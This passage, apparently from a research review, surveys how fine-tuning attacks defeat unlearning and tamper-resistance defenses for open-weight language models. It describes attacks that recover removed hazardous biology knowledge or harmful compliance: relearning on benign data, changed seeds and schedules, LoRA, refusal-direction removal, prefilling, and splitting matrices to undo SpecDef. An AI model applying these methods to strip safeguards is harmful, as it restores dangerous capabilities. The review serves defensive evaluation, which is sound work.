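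In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained on text further from the removed knowledge, such as general biology from the retain set. They compared RMU with negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of hazardous answers relative to the original model, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), used here as ordinary safety training that teaches the model to prefer a refusal. The original model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

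| Method | Before the attack | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Ten examples can't contain the answers to a test of 1,273 questions, and these examples weren't about hazardous biology. With 1,000 of them, all three models recovered completely. RMU did no better than safety training, and no one claims that safety training removes knowledge. NPO resisted recovery best, but it also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by six points.

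Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in defenses built to survive fine-tuning. The published RepNoise model largely went back to answering harmful questions after training on either of two sets of 100 harmless question-and-answer pairs. One set gave the model a new persona and tone, and the other came from a method for finding harmless data that breaks safety training, so neither was a random sample of what an innocent user might train on.

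Their test of TAR measured knowledge rather than refusal. They trained the protected model on TAR's own retain set, and it recovered most of its WMDP biology score. This attack was much larger, at 1,000 steps of 64 examples each. How much the result proves depends on whether the retain set was free of biology text, and Tamirisa and colleagues had already found some in the retain set used for their first released model. Even so, a developer who adopts TAR has to expect that ordinary training on supposedly safe text could undo it.

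Two broader comparisons also found that fine-tuning can undo unlearning. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that retraining on benign data undid both RMU and another unlearning method. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested eleven attacks on a range of methods for unlearning hazardous biology. At least some attacks succeeded against every method, and fine-tuning was especially effective.

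### Shared topic

Hu and colleagues attribute recovery to associations between tokens. Most unlearning losses lower the probability of each token in the forget set but don't break these associations. If training makes the first half of an associated pair likely again, the second half can become likely too.

Researchers tested this on lists of first names. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B until it had memorized the lists, which contained the pair "Anthony Mark", and then applied unlearning until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". This data never included "Mark", yet the model started writing it again. With seven copies of the pair in the original lists, the pair returned in 100% of test cases after 17 steps of relearning. With three copies it returned in 23%, and with one copy it never did.

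So the strength of the link matters, at least for memorized lists. But content alone doesn't easily explain another result from the same toy experiment. Relearning on English text that ended in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while Japanese text with the same ending restored it only 9% of the time, no better than gibberish, so the key word had very little effect outside its usual surroundings.

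### Shared sentence form

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the surroundings are the main cause. They began with BLUR, a benchmark that had sorted relearning data into high, medium and low relevance and found that more relevant data restored more knowledge. BLUR measured recovery after one pass through each set, so the larger sets got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored the knowledge about as well as text about Harry Potter.

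They then set topic against form, using TOFU's invented authors. The model had to forget the full names of certain authors, which TOFU asks for in a standard sentence: what is the full name of the author born in this city on this date? One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors. The second asked the standard question about different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they used

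Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and |s| is the length of a sentence. The same-form set averaged 0.45 against the target questions and the same-topic set 0.23.

The same-form set worked better than the same-topic set with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, for example, the same-form set brought the forgotten names back within a few updates, while the same-topic set never did. This is surprising because the same-topic questions can include the missing name. One of them asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, while the same-form questions never mentioned him. Yet the model trained on the same-topic set still couldn't name the author born in Kuwait City.

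Yoon and colleagues explain this by splitting each answer into template tokens ("The full name of the author is") and keyword tokens (the name). The ratio of average template loss to average keyword loss rose steadily during unlearning, which means that training mostly made the model worse at producing the template. The template appears in every answer, so every example trains the model against it, while each name appears in only a few. Relearning on any author then restores the template, and the model can produce the forgotten names again.

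The proposed remedy, syntactic diversification, rewrites the forget-set questions in many different forms before unlearning. The loss ratio then settled near 1, and after 50 unlearning steps the names didn't come back. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was meant to keep, with an overlap of 0.41 between its answers and the correct ones on the retain set, compared with 0.10 without the rewriting. But the attack still used the original standard question, and an attacker who also varied the wording would be a harder test.

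Form is a convincing explanation for TOFU, where the data are unusually repetitive. The case is weaker for WMDP, whose forget sets are research papers. There the three BLUR sets score 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18 for similarity to the target questions, and such small differences in a character count probably don't explain much. Deeb and Roger's results fit the form explanation better. They unlearned facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so the retraining and test data always shared a format. Their exam questions came from different subjects, and training on subjects such as chemistry could bring back knowledge of business, which a shared topic can't explain.

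### Surviving minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for the cause inside the model. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components and left the minor ones almost as they were. To see what an attack reversed, Xiao and colleagues calculated for each component v_k

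Recovery_k = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩,

where h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models, and the angle brackets measure how far a change points along v_k. A value of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the change. Dominant components often scored above 0.9, and minor ones much lower.

A simplified model of training, which treats the network as linear near its current weights, predicts this pattern:

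Recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T).

Here σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 3% of the change in the second. Existing methods make most of their changes along high-variance components, where an attacker can reverse them fastest. The formula also implies that an attacker who keeps training could eventually reverse the rest. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen in practice because the training signals along minor components cancel out across examples.

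The defense Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts on the minor ones. By itself, MCU achieved little. Under Deeb and Roger's attack, the WMDP biology score of an RMU model rose to 49.8% without MCU and 48.7% with it.

The good results came from combining MCU with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions, and CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) filters dominant components out of each training update. The original model scored 64.0% on WMDP biology, while a model unlearned this way scored 22.8% before the attack and 26.4% after it. Its general knowledge barely declined. On the cybersecurity questions, its score rose from 25.9% to 31.6% after the attack.

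These are some of the best published results against relearning and an exception to the general record of failure. Most of the improvement came from CIR, however. Without MCU, the other two techniques held the biology score to 29.7% after the attack. Adding MCU lowered it by about three points, which may be noise, since Deeb and Roger estimate an uncertainty of up to 5.5 points for tests of this size. MCU made a clearer difference in cybersecurity, where the score after the attack was 31.6% with it and 37.2% without. The tests also focused on relearning attacks, so they don't show how well the combination would resist the full range of methods available to someone with the weights.

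The explanations based on form and on minor components may be the same explanation at two levels. Xiao and colleagues describe the dominant components as directions that many examples share, and many examples also share stock phrases and answer formats. Nobody seems to have checked whether the components that recover first are the ones that encode form. If they are, any ordinary text that uses those directions would repair some of the damage, and text in the same format would repair more. Text on the same topic would still help, but mainly where the model has memorized particular words together.

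### Recovery with no training at all

If unlearning only blocks access to knowledge, an attacker might be able to recover it without any training. Łucki and colleagues brought the RMU model's WMDP biology score back to 64.7%, slightly above its score before unlearning, by removing certain directions from its activations as it ran. They didn't change the weights, so the knowledge must already have been in them.

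In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two such shortcuts on models they had protected with TAR and SEAM. The first is to edit out a direction in the model's activations, without any further training. In a model trained to refuse, activations on harmful and harmless requests differ along this direction, which largely controls refusal. The second, prefilling, supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

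On one benchmark, removing the refusal direction raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. Prefilling alone raised each share by only four percentage points. A request counts as successful in these figures if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, so a single edit would succeed less often. TAR's apparent advantage over SEAM is uncertain, because in another experiment in the same paper, with the same base model and benchmark, the edit got harmful answers from the TAR model 83% of the time. On a different benchmark, TAR gave harmful answers to 29% of requests before any attack.

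*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that similar attacks substantially increased harmful answers from three open-weight models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard. The safety tests in both studies measured refusal, so the attacks didn't recover knowledge that anyone had tried to remove. But they show that a defense can make harmful fine-tuning harder while leaving an easier way to bring out the harmful ability.

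Kuo and colleagues propose training the model against a simulated version of the edit. On a small Gemma model, this lowered the success rate of removing the refusal direction from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. That helps if the aim is to make attacks slightly harder, but most requests still succeeded.

The first released TAR model had an even simpler weakness: its low score depended partly on the question format. When Qi and colleagues asked the WMDP biology questions in the benchmark's standard format, the model scored about 25%, the level of guessing. When they put the same questions in the chat format that the underlying Llama 3 model normally uses, and read the answers from its full replies, the score rose above 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues traced a fault in this model to the biology text in its retain set, and released a second version that didn't show the jump. But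 the second version often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is.

### What this suggests for a suppressed skill

The implications for agents have to be inferred from experiments on facts and refusals. Agentic data are even more repetitive in form than TOFU, since every step uses the same syntax for naming a tool, passing it arguments and returning a result. If unlearning on trajectories mostly suppressed that syntax, training on harmless tool calls in the same format, such as weather lookups, might restore agentic behavior without any examples of long tasks. A developer could try to prevent this by varying the format during unlearning, but a tool-like model must still make single tool calls, so some of the format must survive. This is a fairly strong reason to expect the safeguard to fail if it only hides the skill, but a weak one if it has removed the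 judgement about what to do next, because weather lookups contain little that could teach that judgement. Deeb and Roger's test can't easily tell these cases apart because, as they note, an ability such as coding is hard to split into parts where practicing one doesn't also teach the others.

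## Why do changed settings and longer training defeat tamper-resistant models?

An attacker who fine-tunes a model chooses the data, the size of each training step, how that size changes over time, whether to train every weight or only LoRA's small added matrices, and when to stop. A developer who rehearses attacks before release, as TAR's developers did, has to pick particular settings for them. Other researchers later broke TAR and several similar defenses by using different settings, often with the same data.

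### Running the same attack again

The smallest change is to repeat an attack with the training examples in a different order. Training programs normally shuffle their examples into an order set by a number called the random seed. The original test code for RepNoise, the defense that turns activations on harmful text into noise, did not shuffle, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, changed nothing else, and ran each attack with five seeds. The published results fell within the range they saw, but at the two higher of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended model.

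They then repeated three attacks from the TAR paper on its second released model, which scored about 25% on WMDP biology, the same as random guessing. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. They ran each attack with five random seeds, and the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

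An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so a defense that usually works offers little protection. If an attack succeeds with one seed in five, someone who tries ten seeds has an 89% chance of at least one success.

### A gentler start

The choice of training code also mattered. Both defenses' developers had written their own. When Qi and colleagues ran the same attacks with a widely used Hugging Face trainer, the attacks became stronger and more consistent, and RepNoise gave no visible protection at the learning rates its developers had tested. Some of the defenses' original success therefore probably came from weak attack code.

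Changing the learning-rate schedule revealed the most about TAR. Training often begins with a warmup, in which the learning rate climbs from zero to its full value over a set number of steps. One attack in the TAR paper used a 30-step warmup followed by a constant rate of 0.00002, and it worked with some random seeds but not others. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warmup to 100 steps, which lowered the learning rate at the third step from 0.000002 to about 0.0000006, and made the rate fall gradually after the warmup. With this schedule, the attack recovered most of the lost score every time.

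To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and the size of the gradients during training. Under the old settings, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss shot up. The researchers suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the rest of the attack couldn't repair the damage to the model. With the gentler start, the spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

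This is only a suspicion, because the new schedule changed both the warmup and what came after it. But it fits the early loss spikes that TAR's developers had already changed their objective to prevent. The revised objective apparently still allowed a similar shortcut.

LoRA also broke TAR, as the TAR paper itself reported. Two of its attacks differed only in that one trained all the weights and the other used LoRA, and the LoRA attack largely restored the knowledge. TAR's rehearsals had covered only attacks that trained all the weights. But in the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined, only two of the 28 listed attacks used LoRA, and the main table gave the average. An average can hide a few successful attacks. For example, if 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two brought it to 65%, the average would be only 28%.

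### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues varied the length of the attack. They applied six defenses to each of four models and attacked every combination at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. The defenses were Vaccine, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment), which gives extra weight in safety training to the examples a model forgets most easily. They did not test TAR or RepNoise.

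Each attack used LoRA to fine-tune the model for three passes over 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. This took 3,375 steps, compared with 64 for the attacks simulated during TAR's training. At 21 points during each attack, a judge model scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for usefulness, and 600 multiple-choice questions tested its general ability.

Harmfulness rose between release and the end of the run in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372. This is a weak test because any rise counts, even the smallest, 0.022. The Llama-3.1-8B results are stronger evidence. At the highest learning rate, its six defended versions finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so by then it made almost no difference which defense the developer had used or whether there was one.

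The attacker could sometimes raise harmfulness without losing much general ability. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the general score rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. CTRAP is supposed to make harmful training ruin the model, but on Zephyr-7B harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while the general score fell only from 57.4% to 50.1%. VAA worked better on Qwen3-8B, where harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then declined to 0.241. The general score also dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, which would leave an attacker with a poor model.

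VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception, with harmfulness no higher than 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model was already much weaker than the original, with a general score of 42.5% against 66.4%, so it is hard to tell how much of the resistance came from the defense rather than from damage to the model. VAA was less resistant on the other three models. The attack also stopped after three passes, and a longer one might have succeeded.

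In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over roughly the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. So the attack often didn't need longer training, and several of these defenses barely delayed it.

The study is also limited because each run used one seed and every attack used the same dataset. Zloczower and colleagues chose some of the defended models using the same 600 questions they later used to measure general ability. They adapted SAM-unlearning, originally a method for removing WMDP biology knowledge, to make models refuse harmful requests. All 72 runs therefore tested whether a model would comply, not whether removed knowledge came back.

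### Searching for the strongest attack

An attacker who doesn't know which settings work can have a program search for them. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a toolkit that does this and applies it to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For nearly every pairing of a model with one of nine attacks, the program tried 40 combinations of settings. It kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.

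Without that last condition, the search sometimes selected a model that complied with everything but had lost most of its ability. For example, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the search maximized harmfulness alone.

Even with the condition, every model scored above 0.74 on the same kind of 0-to-1 harmfulness scale under at least one attack. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular kind of manipulative prompt, produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning came close behind, averaging 0.82 when it trained all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, which takes less compute. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

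Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses on each of three models. Under malicious attacks, four of them (Booster, SDD, CRL and RSN-Tune) averaged within 0.04 of the undefended model on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two other defenses cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, and attacks still made those models harmful.

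The TAR model that its developers released looked somewhat better, with worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. It gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses, but it still scored only 24% with a more lenient grader that accepted answers in other forms. Qi and colleagues saw similar damage in TAR's second version, which solved 4.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. On programming problems, its score fell from 54.7% to 21.1%.

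This damage can make a defense look stronger than it is. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measured models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks, each time multiplying the share of WMDP biology questions the model got wrong by its average score on three general tests. A defense scores well on this measure only if the model keeps failing the biology questions while still doing well on the general tests. TAR came last of eleven models. Averaged over the attack, it got 91.7% of the biology questions wrong, while guessing would get 75% wrong. The TAR model must often have failed to give a valid answer, which is poor evidence that it lacked the knowledge. Each test had only 100 questions, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

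### How far a defender can slow training down

These results leave open whether a better-designed defense could hold against all of these settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question mathematically. Domenic Rosati also led the work on RepNoise, so this account of what such defenses can't do comes partly from someone who has built one.

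The central quantity is the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its gradient, or slope, changes as training updates the weights. Where the gradient changes quickly, a long step can overshoot the minimum and increase the loss, so training has to take short steps. If L is the largest rate at which the gradient can change, the best learning rate for ordinary gradient descent is about 1/L, and anything above 2/L can make the training diverge.

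For the fastest method that uses only gradients, on a landscape shaped like a single bowl, the number of steps k that guarantees success is

k ≥ √( 2L · ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖² / ε ) − 1.

Here θ₀ is the released weights, θ\* is the weights the attacker is trying to reach, and the double bars denote the distance between them. The number ε is how close the loss must come to its minimum.

Suppose the distance is 1 and ε is 0.01. If L is 50, the fraction is 2 × 50 / 0.01 = 10,000, its square root is 100, and the attacker needs 99 steps. If the defender multiplies L by 10,000, to 500,000, the fraction becomes 100 million and the attacker needs 9,999 steps, about a hundred times as many. Ordinary gradient descent has a worse guarantee, in which the number of steps grows with the square of L, so the same change would multiply the number of steps by 100 million.

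These figures describe a worst case on a simple loss landscape. A language model's loss landscape is not that simple, and a real attack may need far fewer steps than the guarantee. The formula is more useful for showing what a defender can try to change. A defender could increase the distance between the starting and final weights, but fine-tuning usually ends close to where it begins, and past attempts to move the starting point further away haven't worked well. A defender could also try to trap the attacker's training in a poor local minimum, but these are rare and hard to find in large networks. Rosati and colleagues conclude that changing the curvature is the only practical option.

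They also tested existing defenses at different learning rates. The attack trained each model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions, six at a time, until it scored above 60% on 255 others or had taken 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps over three seeds, or the final score where the models did not reach 60%.

| Model | Score before attack | Rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
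|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7% | Not reached (44.4%) | 223 (uneven runs) | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

Raising the learning rate fivefold from the lowest setting defeats TAR in 126 steps. At the lowest rate, TAR looks almost perfect, so anyone who tested it only there would wrongly conclude that it had removed the knowledge. All ten earlier methods in the full comparison failed at some rate in this range.

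TAR did slow the attack, which took three to seven times as many steps as on the undefended model at the three higher rates. Part of that gap probably comes from TAR's lower starting score, since RMU started slightly lower still and TAR took only two to three times as long as RMU. The delay was still very small in absolute terms, because 66 steps of six questions each is only about 400 questions.

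The table also measures slightly more than recovery. The undefended model began at 48%, so reaching 60% meant learning something new about the test as well as regaining what a defense had removed.

### Raising the curvature and lowering it again

Rosati and colleagues built a defense that directly raises the curvature of the loss. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values measure how much. Their method, Spectral Deformation (SpecDef), picks five weight matrices and multiplies the 25 largest singular values of each by a number α. It then inserts a layer after each matrix that shrinks the result back, so the model computes what it did before. Scores on standard tests moved by at most about one point, even with α set to a billion. But the loss now curves so sharply that training diverges at normal learning rates, and rates small enough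 to be stable are too small to change the weights usefully.

With α at 10,000, every attack on a model that had unlearned WMDP biology diverged at all five learning rates, usually within ten steps. Curvature-aware optimizers didn't get around the defense either when α was high enough. This resistance is far stronger than any in the table, but it holds only against attackers who don't modify the model before training it.

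An attacker who inspects the model can undo SpecDef without any training by multiplying each inserted layer back into its neighbour. A defender might find a way to hide the change, so Rosati and colleagues proved a more general result. Under standard assumptions about how networks are built, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only through the singular values of the weight matrices. If the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M, an attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by adding at most (k − 1) · n layers.

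The attacker spreads the stretching across several matrices. Suppose a defended matrix stretches some direction by a factor of a million. The attacker replaces it with three matrices that each stretch that direction by a factor of 100. Since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million, the model's output stays the same, but no single matrix stretches the direction by an extreme amount, so training can proceed.

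Experiments on one defended layer followed the prediction closely. With α at 100,000, one added layer let the attack reach 62% in 130 steps. With α at a million the attack needed two added layers, and with α at a billion it needed three, so multiplying α by 10,000 required only two more layers. The attack succeeded when the stretching per layer was about 300 times or less, and failed when it was 1,000 times or more.

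Undoing the defense takes more memory and computation when the developer has applied it to every layer. On a model with 360 million parameters, an α of 100,000 forced the attacker to make the defended model about four times larger. With α at 10 million, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. This is a real burden, but a small one for anyone able to fine-tune a large model. The attacker may not have to keep the larger model, because the added layers are linear and it should be possible to multiply them back together after training.

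Attackers can use the same trick against other defenses. At the lowest learning rate, about 2,600 steps of harmful training left a RepNoise model's harmfulness at 10%. When Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to that model with α at 1,000 before the harmful training, harmfulness reached 70% in 40 steps. They think this may be because RepNoise works by flattening the loss, and moderate stretching restores the gradients the attacker needs.

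The theorem applies to defenses that leave the model's behavior unchanged and only slow training. It doesn't rule out a defense that moves the attacker's target further away because the model really lacks something. The argument that this distance is hard to increase rests on experience with fine-tuning, not on a proof.

### What a higher cost can buy

Defenders can reply that a safeguard may still be valuable if it makes attacks harder on average, even if it fails in the worst case. Qi and colleagues accept this in principle and compare the problem with certifying safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to buyers because it specifies the tools and the time.

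TamperBench contains some evidence for this reply. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a deliberately weak attack, in which only 2% of the data was harmful and training lasted at most 64 steps. The tuned Booster lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and the tuned TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Neither helped against the full attack, where every defended model scored at least 0.82. Still, the weak attack resembles a company fine-tuning a model on customer records it hasn't checked carefully, and that kind of accident is worth preventing.

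Rosati and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider slower training useful when nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard, for instance to stop users from removing safety training by accident. They expect a higher training cost to deter only attackers with little skill or money, not a state that wants help with weapons.

Careless users are a smaller part of the problem for agentic training. A company might fine-tune a tool-like model on its own support logs, some of which contain long sequences of tool calls, and get a more autonomous model than it intended. A modest safeguard could prevent that. But most people who train agents do it on purpose, for ordinary commercial reasons, and they would follow a standard recipe with a warmup, a decaying learning rate and often LoRA, run on well-tested software. TAR failed under these conditions, so even an attacker with no special knowledge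 of the defense would probably have used settings that beat it.

How much a defense hinders an attacker also depends on the kind of delay it causes. Someone planning weeks of agentic training would care a great deal about a defense that made any run five times longer, but would hardly notice one that added about 50 steps at the start and then stopped working. The early-spike explanation of TAR's failure suggests that its delay is fixed, and the table is consistent with that, but nobody has measured TAR's effect on a long run. SpecDef's effect is closer to multiplying the length of the run, until the attacker removes the defense.

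Published claims are a poor guide to how much training it takes to defeat a tamper-resistant model. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, defense papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the most that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred. Even an accurate figure describes only the delay before the first team converts the model and publishes the result.

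### Which of these failures concern optimization alone

In the formula for the number of steps, the curvature L describes the landscape around the released weights, whatever the attacker wants to teach, so failures that depend on L should carry over to skills. Failures that depend on the distance to θ\* may not, because that distance depends on what the model already has and what the attacker wants it to have.

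Changing the seed, trainer or schedule, or switching to LoRA, defeats these defenses without any change to the training data, because the defenses covered only some of the ways training can proceed. RepNoise protected refusals and TAR protected knowledge, yet new seeds and a better trainer defeated both, which is good evidence that the weakness doesn't depend on what the developer is protecting. Defenses against SFT on trajectories would probably have the same weakness, since that training uses the same loss, optimizers and software. The inference is weaker for RL, which changes the training signal as well as the settings.

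TAR's early gradient spike may not recur in the same form if a developer uses a different objective, such as penalizing success at long tasks, but a similar shortcut is likely. Any method that trains against a short simulated attack rewards the model for defeating that attack in the easiest way available, and disrupting the first few steps is easier than removing a skill. Before trusting a low score, a developer could check for such a shortcut by plotting gradients during an attack, as Qi and colleagues did.

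Searching over settings might help an attacker even more with agents than with dangerous knowledge. To pick the best of 40 runs, an attacker needs a way to score them. For knowledge about pathogens, public multiple-choice questions are only a rough substitute for an expert's judgement, but a program can often check whether an agent finished its tasks. Each trial would take more work with agents, because each test involves many steps with real tools.

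Zloczower and colleagues' results and TamperBench apply less directly to safeguards against agentic training, because both measure refusal, which hides an ability without removing it. If a safeguard also hides an ability, for instance by teaching a capable model to stop after one step and hand control back to the user, their results apply almost unchanged and we should expect it to fail quickly. But they give little evidence of how long it would take to teach a model to judge what to do next if it can't already. TamperBench's ranking of attacks is even more specific to refusal, because jailbreak-tuning exploits a conflict between being helpful and being safe, which isn't involved when a model lacks a skill.

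An agentic safeguard might do better than these tests suggest in only one respect. Attacks can damage a model's general ability, and this matters more for an agent because its errors compound. TamperBench allows an attack to lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by up to a tenth. In a 20-step task where no mistake can be repaired, a fall from 98% to 95% in the chance of getting each step right lowers the completion rate from 67% to 36%. A result like VAA's on Qwen3, where attackers gained a more harmful but much weaker model, would therefore be a better outcome for a defender trying to stop attackers from building agents. That attack used only harmful data, though, and did nothing to preserve other abilities. Trajectories of an agent repairing programs would exercise general abilities throughout training, so agentic training seems more likely to repair such damage than to cause it.

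The limit on slowing training carries over most completely to agentic training, because its derivation doesn't depend on the content of the data. SpecDef likewise blocks training on every subject, including training by honest users. A developer could use it now to hinder agentic SFT, but an informed attacker could remove it with the same modest effort as before.

A model whose agentic skill is only hidden probably has weights close to ones that display it, so few obstacles remain once an attacker has found settings that keep training stable. A model that never had the skill would start further away and would still have to learn it after the attacker had found those settings.

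## What happened when the thing removed was a skill?

Researchers have directly tested removing skills, but only skills much smaller than acting as an agent, such as multiplying, reading Korean or recognizing objects in photographs. Small models can learn these skills, so it is practical to train a comparison model that never had the skill.

### Blocking a task before release

One early attempt predates TAR by about two years. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a model that gives an attacker no better start on a chosen task than a network with random weights. They call such a model self-destructing, although it doesn't collapse under attack as SEAM and CTRAP are meant to. For an attacker with n training examples, they measure the value of the released model as

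E_n(θ) = max over f of M(f(θ, D_n)) − max over f of M(f(θ_r, D_n)).

D_n is the attacker's data, f is a way of fine-tuning, and M is the resulting performance. θ is the released weights and θ_r is a set of random weights. Each maximum means the attacker tries many ways of fine-tuning and keeps the best. If E_n is zero or less, the attacker gains nothing from using the released model.

Like TAR, the method simulates attacks on a copy of the model while preserving the model's performance on a permitted task. It also keeps tuning the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer, so the attacks get stronger as training goes on. On a task with two possible answers, a model could score badly by always choosing the wrong one, which would reveal the right one. The method therefore corrects for reversed answers before it scores an attack.

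Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a collection of professional biographies. The permitted task was identifying a person's profession, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. The attacker could try 50 combinations of settings, with up to 1,000 training steps in each. However much data the attacker had, the blocked model identified gender about as well as a random network given the same training. Simulated attacks of 16 steps were enough to achieve this. With no simulated steps, the method removed gender information from the model's current activations, but fine-tuning worked as well as it did on an undefended model.

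This is a success for the defender, but on an easy case. Before the researchers replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", even a random network could learn the blocked task from ten biographies, so the original model had only a modest advantage for the defense to remove. The researchers also measured only how much data an attacker needs, and left compute requirements and attacks with adapters such as LoRA to later work. Compute matters more for an agentic safeguard, because an attacker using RL can generate as many attempts as the budget allows.

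In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) pursued the same goal with image models. In their main experiment, they took a classifier trained on ten easy types of photograph and tried to stop anyone from fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Their method alternates ordinary training on the permitted task with simulated attacks of up to 50 steps, using varied learning rates and batch sizes. Maximizing cross-entropy made the defender's training unstable, so they replaced it with losses that level off as the defense succeeds, such as one that pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all classes.

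After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, the undefended model scored 85% on CIFAR-10, a network trained from scratch scored 63%, and the model defended with SOPHON scored 15%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The defense lowered accuracy on the permitted task only from 99.6% to 96.2%. It also worked on an image generator that the researchers wanted to keep from producing faces. After 20 passes through the face data, the defended generator's error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch.

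Those classifier attacks used a simple optimizer with the same learning rate for every weight. Optimizers that adapt the rate to each weight did better, and accuracy was still rising when the runs ended, so Deng and colleagues trained for another 30 passes through the data. The SOPHON model reached 75.6% accuracy with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta. With Adagrad, it averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some runs probably broke the defense while others barely raised accuracy.

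SOPHON's simulated attacks had all used Adam, so an unfamiliar optimizer can't explain why Adam succeeded. The attack's length is a better explanation, since the longer runs took about 12,500 steps. Deng and colleagues reply that the attacker gained only 10 to 13 percentage points over training from scratch and needed about ten times as long. That is a reasonable defense for small image classifiers. But training a large language model from scratch costs so much more than fine-tuning one that an attacker would accept a fine-tuning run ten times as long.

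### Recovery through the permitted data

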